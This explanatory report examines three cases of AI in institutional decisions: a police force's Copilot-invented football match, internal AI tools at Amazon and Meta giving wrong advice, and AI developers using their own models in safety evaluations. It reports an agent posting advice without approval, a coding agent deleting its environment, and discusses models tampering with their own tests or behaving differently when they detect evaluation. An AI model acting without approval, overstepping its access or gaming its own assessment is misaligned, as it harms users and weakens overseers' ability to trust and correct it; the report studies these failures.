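Cooke identified these errors in the report for the 24 October meeting:

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; West Midlands Police's own records said about 2,000 |
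| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one such case; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
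| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The number of Dutch officers the force cited grew as it came under pressure to justify its advice. The letter of 10 October said that the Dutch police had deployed 2,000, which matched the force's records, but the report two weeks later said 5,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers on the call, but when discussing a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure a "professional assumption". A mix-up between the two cities could explain this error without AI being involved.

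The river claim is worse than an exaggeration because it presented a victim as a perpetrator. Cooke accepted that there was significant disorder in Amsterdam, but concluded that the force overstated its scale and the Maccabi fans' part in it.

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look more serious or the fans more dangerous. If each had been an independent slip, equally likely to strengthen or weaken the case for a ban, the chance of all seven strengthening it would be 1 in 128. The real odds are less extreme, since some errors may share a source and the inspectors did not list every mistake. But carelessness alone would probably have produced at least a few errors in the fans' favour.

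### How much difference Copilot made

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. One interviewee from the force said it came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee, which saw confidential evidence, found that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query. The committee did not say which ones, so outsiders cannot tell how many rows of the table came from AI.

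The invented match received most of the attention, but it probably did little to persuade anyone. The sentence about it gave a date and a competition and did not accuse the fans of anything. A claim that hundreds of them had hunted for Muslims would do far more to persuade a committee worried about public safety. If Copilot supplied any of the claims about violence, those mattered more than the match.

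The timing is the best argument that Copilot did not cause the ban. The group made its decision on 16 October, and Cooke, who reviewed a recording of that day's briefing, found that it contained neither the errors in the earlier letter nor those in the later report. As early as 8 October, the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, had told the Home Office that the "working assumption" was that no away fans would attend. In IOPC (2026), the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, says that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but this can be true only of the later decision to uphold it.

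Copilot could still have influenced the first decision indirectly. The chair had received the gold commander's letter, which contained AI-sourced claims, six days before the group voted to advise a zero allocation, in effect a ban. Cooke also observes that the commanders would have had the inaccurate information in mind when they chose what to recommend. Neither he nor the Home Affairs Committee dates the Copilot search, so it may have come before or after the force settled on its preference.

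Even without AI, the force would probably have recommended a ban, given its worries about protests and its reading of events in Amsterdam. Copilot's clearest effect was on the meeting of 24 October, when the group was supposed to reconsider from the beginning and could still change its mind before the match. The police gave members a document that was less accurate than the briefings they had already heard.

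### Confirmation bias and AI search

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and too readily accept evidence that supports what one already believes. Cooke concluded that it affected both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly officers presented them, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed. Neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the police.

An AI search can make this bias worse. Neither inquiry published the wording of the Copilot query, but an officer who asks "What trouble have Maccabi fans caused at matches in Britain?" has already assumed there was trouble. With an ordinary search engine, the officer would have to find a match report, and failing to find one might raise doubts. A language model can invent a match and describe it, with a date, in a sentence ready to paste into a report.

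People are also less likely to check an answer they expected. If Copilot had written that the Amsterdam match was peaceful, an officer would probably have questioned it, because it contradicted what the force believed. The mention of a previous match in London was unsurprising and did not affect the argument, so nobody had much reason to look it up.

Anyone who had tried to use the information would have discovered the mistake. The obvious next step was to ask the police in London how Maccabi's fans had behaved at the supposed West Ham match two years earlier, and they would have replied that there had been no match. Cooke notes that the force spoke only to Dutch police and apparently did not contact forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. Those forces could have described the fans' recent behaviour, which was more relevant than another account of Amsterdam.

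The Home Affairs Committee believes that the police also cut themselves off from information that could have challenged their view of the fans. The force consulted many local groups but did not speak to representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after recommending the ban. It did consult the Community Security Trust, which represents Jewish communities on security matters. The Trust's representative warned the police that he did not speak for local people, and that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community.

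The force also had important evidence in its own intelligence log, which recorded threats against Maccabi fans from people in Birmingham. A search of the public web would have been very unlikely to find this. But the police evidence to the advisory group concentrated on the danger from the fans. Unlike in the invented factory, where nobody had written down the operators' magnet, the police had the organisational context and gave it too little weight.

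An assistant could have been useful if officers had asked it to argue against the ban. They could have asked it to list recent away matches where Maccabi fans caused no serious trouble, and to name the police force responsible for each. The assistant could have invented some of those matches too, but officers could have checked them by calling the forces named.

### Why the checks failed

The false match passed from a staff member's search into the silver commander's report, then through approval at the most senior level of the force, and finally to the advisory group. At least seven checks might have caught this or another error:

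| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The force's intelligence unit | Some material bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report |
| Control over AI use | The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and staff did not initially tell the chief constable or his assistant |
| Notes of the Dutch call | The officer disposed of them, and nobody had recorded the call |
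| Approval by senior officers | They approved claims that the force had not properly validated |
| The advisory group | Its members did not challenge the police evidence sufficiently |
| A review by the UK Football Policing Unit | The review is dated 21 October, two days before the force submitted its report |
| The police and crime commissioner | He accepted the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence |

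Bypassing the intelligence unit was probably the most serious of these failures, because checking sources was part of the unit's job. Later readers would reasonably assume that a police report contained verified intelligence. The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but nothing in the report distinguished a Copilot answer from a record of the Dutch call.

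Disclosing the use of Copilot would have helped more than banning it. The force had not authorised the tool, but a staff member used it anyway. A note beside the West Ham sentence saying "Copilot search, not checked" would have shown every later reader that the sentence needed checking. The staff member may have had little incentive to write one, since that would have meant admitting to breaking the rules. An organisation that wants honest labels therefore needs an approved way to use the tool, or staff will hide where their information came from.

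An officer could have checked the claims about Amsterdam against the missing notes, though the notes could not have exposed the error about the West Ham match. The email based on the notes survived, but the documents and the witnesses' accounts did not agree, and even inspectors with the power to question everyone involved could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said.

The advisory group could have found several errors without access to police intelligence. The Home Affairs Committee points out that events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. In the committee's view, the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. As a result, the police had eight days to write a justification for a ban they had already obtained, while under heavy public criticism.

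Members also had reasons not to challenge the police advice. They relied on the police for expertise, and Cooke criticised the seniority and unusually large number of police representatives at the meetings. Two councillors on the group had campaigned against the match. The Home Affairs Committee could neither conclude nor rule out that political pressure decided the matter.

Adding people to a chain of approval helps only if each of them does some checking. Suppose four people read a report and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing a false match. All four would miss it about 6% of the time. If three of them assume the fourth has checked the facts, it gets through 50% of the time, even though four people have approved the report.

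Foster's evidence shows that someone can read the right source and still miss the problem. On 1 December he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report on the violence in Amsterdam. The report contradicted what West Midlands Police had told the advisory group, but in the same session Foster said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although his own inquiries were continuing.

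The errors became public after somebody leaked the report to the press. The force had failed to remove sensitive intelligence from it before sharing it. Journalists at *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the report's claims and published the answers on 23 November, more than two weeks after the match. They needed no special knowledge of AI because they checked with the people the report was supposed to describe.

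### What the chief constable told Parliament

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the invented match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. When he returned on 6 January with a note on the subject, he said the force had "got to the bottom of" it and blamed a Google search. He also told the MPs that West Midlands Police did not use AI.

He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, six weeks after the first denial. He wrote that the match had come from Copilot and that his earlier answer reflected an honest belief based on advice from others. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him the truth before he gave evidence. But other people in the force knew by 6 January that someone had used AI, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" about a question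 it had already asked him.

The denials passed through the force much as the original error had. Guildford repeated what his staff had told him without asking to see the search behind it, and his rank gave their account more authority. If the report had listed its sources, the force could have answered the MPs' question on the first day.

### Consequences for the force and its staff

On 14 January, the day Cooke's letter appeared, Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that she called several of the claims about Amsterdam exaggerated or "simply untrue". Guildford announced his retirement that Friday and received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The acting chief constable, Scott Green, apologised to the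 local Jewish community.

The police watchdog, the IOPC, opened its own investigation on 19 January. The New Arab reported that the force also referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI tools. By 26 August, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and told five people they were under investigation.

According to the IOPC, the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. All three face investigation for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of the five had a case to answer, and said disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

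In January the force paused staff access to Copilot, according to The Gentle Light's news summary *West Midlands Police will work to rebuild relations*. By September it had said it no longer allowed AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It is unclear from these reports whether staff can now use Copilot for other tasks, such as drafting routine emails.

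Removing Copilot would not fix the force's record keeping. *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) identified poor record keeping as a common cause of weaknesses across the organisation and gave the force's information governance the lowest of four grades. It also gave the force's risk management arrangements the highest grade. The auditors examined how the force maintains and oversees its list of risks and did no assurance work on the Maccabi case, so that grade does not show that any particular risk assessment is accurate.

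### New rules on AI in police advice

Concern about police use of AI has since spread beyond Birmingham. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports an investigation into a Derbyshire detective's alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reports that forces in England and Wales were told in October to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements.

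The inspectorate's final report appeared in September under a new chief inspector, Michelle Skeer. It called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 further recommendations. Police Professional reports that the inspectorate wants chief constables to apply robust quality checks to intelligence and risk assessments prepared with AI. It also wants new guidance for advisory groups by the end of 2026, under which members would declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the material.

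A declaration would have alerted the Birmingham group to the West Ham match, if the staff member had been willing to make one. Someone could then have checked the match by looking up a fixture list. But a rule limited to AI-generated material would not have required anyone to check the figure of 5,000 officers, which Guildford called a professional assumption. To catch that error as well, the force would have had to check every important claim against its source, whether a person or an AI had written it.

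## Wrong advice from internal AI tools at Amazon and Meta

Many companies connect an AI assistant to their own wikis, files and messages, hoping that its advice will reflect how the company works. In March 2026 it emerged that engineers at Amazon and Meta had followed wrong advice from internal AI tools. Amazon's tool had relied on an outdated wiki. Meta's agent posted its answer on a staff forum without approval, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for almost two hours.

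### Amazon's outages in March

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March. On 2 March it showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and on 5 March customers could not pay, see prices or check their account details for nearly six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

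Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, devoted the next weekly operations meeting to the problem and asked staff to attend, which is normally optional. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions of the note.

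Amazon replied on its corporate website that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Amazon's statement does not identify which outage followed the bad advice, so outsiders cannot attribute the 6.3 million lost orders to that advice.

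The draft note described a pattern going back to the third quarter, while Amazon counted a few outages within one week, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier incidents even if only one outage that week involved an AI tool. The deletion does not show whether the sentence was wrong, since an editor may also remove a sentence because it is embarrassing.

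The dispute over approvals is harder to resolve. Internal documents reportedly set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, and NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes. If that rule covered every change, with or without AI assistance, Amazon could have made approvals stricter for everyone and still truthfully deny introducing a rule for AI users. But such a rule would not explain the requirement in the briefing note, which singled out AI-assisted changes. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* presents the extra senior reviews as fact, although Amazon denies them.

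### Whether AI was part of the cause

Amazon's statement is wrong to call the cause of the incident "unrelated to AI", because by Amazon's own account the engineer followed advice from an AI tool. The tool drew a wrong conclusion from a wiki that nobody had updated, the engineer acted on it, and the system let the mistake spread. Amazon blames systems that let a "user error" have too broad an impact. It has good reason to concentrate on the spread, because a system in which one engineer's mistake can disrupt a shop needs repair wherever the mistake came from.

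An AI-written answer can leave out signs that its source is out of date. Someone who opens an old wiki page can usually see the date of its last edit, and may notice dead links or the name of a team that no longer exists. The engineer might still have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the wiki did not state the advice outright, in which case the engineer might not have found it there.

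The cause a company records influences what it fixes. A company that records only "user error" may retrain the user and leave the page unchanged for the next person. Amazon says it addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

In an earlier incident, in December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes itself, according to the Financial Times. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In the wiki incident, the tool's advice already went through a person before it affected the live system, and the mistake still got through.

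### The forum post at Meta

The Information first reported the Meta incident after seeing an internal incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view.

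Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The company said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that a person could also have given a bad answer. Clayton said that a disclaimer in the footer identified the agent as a bot, and that the employee dealing with it knew this. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

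Clayton is right that people post wrong answers on staff forums. But a person might have tested the advice first, as The Verge points out, and colleagues would have some idea of how reliable that person was. The agent also skipped a review step. It was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer who had requested it, who might have caught the mistake before deciding whether to post.

Skitka's flight experiment suggests that a disclaimer is weak protection, because the students often followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew to be fallible. A company also cannot rely on staff to "know better", since people mostly ask for advice on things they do not know. The "other checks" are more useful because a company can require them. For example, it could have a second person review any change to who can see user data, and have engineers try the change on test data first.

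### How an assistant retrieves internal documents

An assistant that answers from a company's own documents typically uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the user's request, as *Context Collapse* (2026) explains, which gives the model access to material such as HR policies that it could not have learned from the open web. A simple version has five steps, and organisational context can go missing at each one:

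1. The software copies pages, files and messages from the systems that the company has connected. Facts that exist only in a notebook or in somebody's memory never enter the process.
2. It cuts each document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A warning at the top of a page can end up in a different passage from the instruction it qualifies.
3. When somebody asks a question, the software excludes passages that this person has no permission to read. The model may get no sign that they exist.
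4. The software turns the question into numbers as well, ranks the remaining passages by how closely they match, and keeps the top few. An old procedure can match as well as its replacement, because both are about the same subject.
5. The model receives the question and the chosen passages, and writes an answer. Unless one of the passages happens to mention it, the model does not know who else depends on the machine, database or account in question.

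Amazon's tool gave wrong advice because it relied on an outdated source. It is unclear from The Verge's account whether Meta's agent also used an old document or simply made a mistake. Its advice did not prevent a change that let the wrong people see sensitive data. A model can miss this kind of consequence when it has information about how to make a change but not about whom the change will affect.

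Old systems make this harder. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of the AI code-review company CodeRabbit says that large companies have a lot of old code with little documentation for an AI to search. He describes one case in which an assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. Releasing it would have brought down the database.

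### What models do with outdated documents

The most direct test of the problem seen at Amazon is *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026). The paper uses 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and online platform rules. It counts a failure only if a model answered correctly without a document but incorrectly after receiving an outdated one.

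When the researchers supplied the old document with its year and no instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When they told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

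A model that follows a document after being told to do so is partly just following instructions. But companies have a good reason to give that instruction, since their own leave policy is a better guide to an employee's leave than anything a model learned from the web. Ahmed and colleagues tested only questions that their models could already answer correctly without the document. A model was probably never trained on a factory's procedure for clearing jams, so if it receives only the old version, it has no better answer from its training to use instead.

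Adding company documents can still help a lot if they are current. Without documents, the smaller Qwen model correctly answered only 61% of questions about recent medical changes. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied up-to-date documents, the four models they tested across all subjects followed the documents in 97–100% of trials.

A label such as "Withdrawn on 2 November 2026" is much more useful to a model than "Published in March 2023". For 50 of the changes, the researchers kept the old document the same and varied only the date of the question, so that the document was valid in one version and out of date in the other. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47, or in all 50 when a small table gave the same information.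 Smaller models improved less.

The models in that date experiment are now old, but newer agents also have trouble telling a live record from an abandoned one. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. They gave 12 agents access to its systems and asked each agent eight questions, three times each. Every question depended on a fact that no document stated. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of its 24 attempts right. The best agent running GPT-6 Astra got 13, and no agent running any of the other four models got more than 6.

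In one question, the agents had to find which engineer had the most open items on the product roadmap. The company had two roadmap projects, an old one that had stopped changing and a live one, with no indication of which was the right one. All 36 attempts failed. Gruenbaum and colleagues write that the four strongest agents "answered quickly, and wrongly". These agents made fewer searches on this question and a similar one about renewal offers than on any other, and they never declined to answer.

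The same agents did much better when the data identified the authoritative source. Two sales systems recorded different amounts for one deal, and a field on one of the records named the system the company treated as authoritative. Claude Fable 5.1 found and used that field in all six attempts. Like the result with withdrawal dates, this suggests that a company should state which record is authoritative rather than leave the model to work it out.

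Gruenbaum and colleagues marked refusals to answer as wrong because every question had an answer. In a factory, however, the best reply could be "these two procedures conflict, so ask the safety manager". *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) does test whether agents recognise when a company's records are insufficient to establish an answer.

### A procedure replaced last month

Suppose that after the near miss, the factory with the carton sealer rewrites its procedure for clearing jams. Under the old procedure, operators had to switch off the power and open the guard. Compressed air can still drive the sealing head after the power is off, so the new procedure also requires operators to lock off the power and release the air. It takes effect on 2 November. In December, an operator on the night shift asks the factory's assistant, "How do I clear a jam on the carton sealer?"

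The search finds four relevant documents. In this invented case, 1 would be a perfect match with the question:

| Document | Last changed | Match | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page, "Clearing jams on the carton sealer" | 24 November 2026, to correct a spelling | 0.91 | Switch off the power, open the guard |
| Training slides | June 2024 | 0.88 | Switch off the power, open the guard |
| Supervisor's chat message | 20 November 2026 | 0.84 | "We're behind, skip the air step tonight" |
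| New procedure, "Isolating packing machinery" | 2 November 2026 | 0.79 | Lock off the power, release the air, open the guard |

The new procedure scores lowest because it covers every packing machine and never uses the word "jam". If the software passes on the two best matches, the model receives only the old procedure. Its answer will be clear and faithful to its sources, but dangerous to follow.

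Passing on all four documents gives the model the new procedure and three others that contradict it. This is better because the model could then detect the conflict. But two of the other three agree with each other, so an answer based on the most common version would still be wrong.

Sorting by date would make things worse, because the spelling correction would put the old wiki page at the top, followed by the supervisor's message, which suited one busy night. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests similar cases with 138 questions about policies that change over time. In 18 of them, a recent Slack message contradicts the official policy. Ahmed and colleagues found that a ranking that took dates into account reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Most of the gain disappeared without dates, and incorrect dates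 could make the ranking favour the outdated document.

The more dependable fix is to mark the wiki page and the slides "Withdrawn on 2 November 2026, replaced by *Isolating packing machinery*". The software has to attach this notice to every passage from those documents, because otherwise step 2 may separate the notice from the instruction. To deal with the chat message, the factory also needs a rule that only approved procedures count as authority for work on machines.

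Anyone investigating the near miss needs to know what the procedure said on the day it happened, so the old page is worth keeping, even though deleting it would be simpler. Questions about the past are common enough that *MMEnterprise-Bench* tests them separately. If both versions show the dates they were valid, an assistant can give the investigator the old procedure and the operator the current one.

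### What more documents cannot supply

Suppose the air gauge on one sealer sticks at zero. The maintenance fitters know this and check the pressure another way, but nobody has written it down. An operator who follows the new procedure exactly could open the guard while the air is still under pressure. Connecting more systems to the assistant would not reveal the faulty gauge or the magnet in the drawer.

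Some unwritten arrangements leave a trace, and wider access can help to find them. In the fictional company that Gruenbaum and colleagues generated, one customer's contract showed a service credit of zero. But on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, which would have made 20, so it was owed the maximum of 15%. An agent with access only to the contracts could not have found this. With access to the calls and tickets too, Claude Fable 5.1 answered every question of this kind correctly in one of its two set-ups. The test was easier than the task often is in practice, because somebody had stated the whole rule on a recorded call.

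Permissions need a different solution. The near-miss report may explain exactly how the air moved the sealing head, but the factory restricts access to it because it names the injured worker's colleagues and managers.

The injury happened in an earlier accident on another line, which the report discusses for comparison, so an operator's search will not return the report. Giving the assistant wider access might improve its answer but could also reveal the names, and the Meta incident shows how seriously a company may treat even two hours of unauthorised access. Having somebody write a short version of the report that every operator can read is safer.

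Documents can only partly show who is affected. If the sealer shares its air supply with a clamp on the next machine, releasing the air could drop whatever the clamp is holding. A piping drawing would show the connection if it is up to date and the software can read it, but it would not show that a contractor is working under the clamp tonight. The operator has to look or ask the shift supervisor. Rating risk at a particular site also requires looking or asking, because the risk depends on what people there are doing.

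More documents also mean more copies to maintain. The factory had its old procedure in two places, and a real company may have copies of a procedure in twenty. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) gives AI agents a guide to keeping a company wiki in which every note cites its sources and a log records each change. These records would help whoever replaces a procedure find the notes that still rely on the old one.

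Staff who catch a wrong answer can also help, if they have a reason to report it. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Amazon's engineers were told in guidance from October to document where AI does not help their work and to share this with colleagues and managers. The guidance describes such a result as "a finding, not a failing". It is about productivity, but reporting wrong answers in the same way would let a company see which of its pages are producing bad advice.

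The person who signs off a new procedure is well placed to check that the old one is no longer in use. Before the next shift starts, they can ask the assistant what an operator would ask, in an operator's words, and see which procedure it returns.

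## AI developers that use their own models in safety assessments

AI developers use their own models to help decide whether new models are safe to release. A model may repair the software that runs safety tests, question another model and score its answers, search old conversations for misuse, or criticise a draft risk report. People still approve the release, but a model has produced or processed much of their evidence. That model may share the faults of the one under review, and is sometimes the same model.

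### A model that repaired its own tests

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, staff used the model extensively to debug "its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model tasks, records what it does and calculates its score. If a fault stops an hour-long task after ten minutes, the model will seem less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. A bad repair could remove the error message without correcting the score.

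Anthropic mainly worried that a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's intentions, could tamper with the tests used to assess it. It did not consider this risk significant for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and the company had found no evidence of them. The second reason is partly circular if Opus 4.6 helped repair the tests used to look for such goals. In a later risk update for another model, Anthropic listed altering the results of safety research among the ways a model could cause serious harm.

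Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* also argues that Opus 4.6 was too unreliable on complex tasks to undermine its own assessment, whatever its intentions. This is reasonable, since hiding sabotage from expert colleagues is harder than fixing a bug. But the argument weakens as models improve.

Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate concern than sabotage. In one test reported in the system card, Opus 4.6 had to find the root causes of 335 failures in real business software. It fully identified the causes of 117 (35%) and scored zero on 136. Debugging an evaluation is easier than diagnosing a bank's computers because staff can often see whether a repair has worked. Even so, Anthropic warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. In describing the practice, Anthropic does not say how many changes the model made, who reviewed them, or whether any affected a published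 score.

### How Anthropic approved Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules under which more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. In February 2026, one of its thresholds applied to any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The system card describes how the company decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it:

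1. Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different points in its training and counted the highest score that any version achieved.
2. On the automated research tasks, Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for easily ruling out the threshold.
3. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. None believed that the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools.
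4. Specialist teams summarised the findings in a report, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. Anthropic also consulted outside experts.
5. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received the report and the criticism, and made the final decision.

It is therefore clear who was responsible for the decision, but harder to tell what persuaded them. The automated tests could no longer settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey and on "qualitative impressions" of how the model handled long, complex tasks. The survey covered only 16 people. If one employee in ten had thought the model could do the job, there would still be an almost one in five chance that a random group of 16 included none of them.

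Some of the 16 also thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. This view had some support, as an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance in one test. Anthropic acknowledged that the judgement was difficult, and prepared the sabotage report partly so that its safeguards would not depend on that judgement. The report appeared on 10 February, after the release.

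In its account of the decision, Anthropic does not say what the stress testers objected to, whether it changed anything in response, or how the two decision owners weighed the survey against the test scores. An organisation copying the process would have to work out these steps itself.

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR had seen some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that the company's process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for the next major version. Anthropic (2026) has since revised the policy several times, most recently in July.

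### Models as examiners and judges

Much of the evidence about how a Claude model behaves comes from an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on about 30 aspects of its behaviour, including honesty.

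People could not easily do this much work between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, and one person who took half an hour to read and score each session would need 1,150 hours, or about 29 working weeks. The company also uses the audit to support its public statements. When it launched Mythos 5, it cited its automated assessment as evidence that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model.

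A developer can avoid having a model grade itself by using an older one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in the same online summary, reports that Opus 4.6 did some of the grading for Mythos Preview. But the two models come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same material. If both tend to describe unfinished tasks as complete, the older one may not flag this error in the newer one's work. AI checkers in the code-auditing experiments also accepted false assurances too readily. It can even be difficult to keep track of which model produced which output. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6.

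Developers usually check a judge model by having people grade some of the same transcripts and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. A high rate of agreement can mislead when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose people find deception in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and the judge flags ten of these and no others. The judge and the people agree on 99% of the transcripts, but the judge has missed half the deception. A developer should therefore report the share of cases found by people that the judge also flagged.

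However accurate a judge is, it can only score what happens during the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Dangerous behaviour may therefore not appear until after release. Anthropic tries to measure the effect of this awareness by examining a model's internal activity. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with tools for reading that activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested seems to have influenced a specific choice.

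*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness on 43% of its transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic's wording leaves the frequency of this awareness unclear, and that the company gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. If awareness made the model more careful, the audit would be too reassuring. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had suppressed internal signs of test awareness and run the audit again. Doing this for each new model and comparing the two sets of results would help answer the objection.

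### Searching for what people missed

Models are most useful when there is too much for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and nothing logged suspicious requests.

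Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. Reading 133 million exchanges at one minute each would have taken more than 1,200 people a year. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations.

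The people who checked the model's work found no clearly concerning misuse in the 62 conversations that mattered most, although a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The model was therefore more suspicious of these conversations than they were. Too much suspicion is better than too little in a search tool, but this result does not show how many dangerous conversations the model missed. The Next Web mentions no check of unflagged conversations. Anthropic could test for misses by hiding invented dangerous conversations among the real ones and counting how many the model finds.

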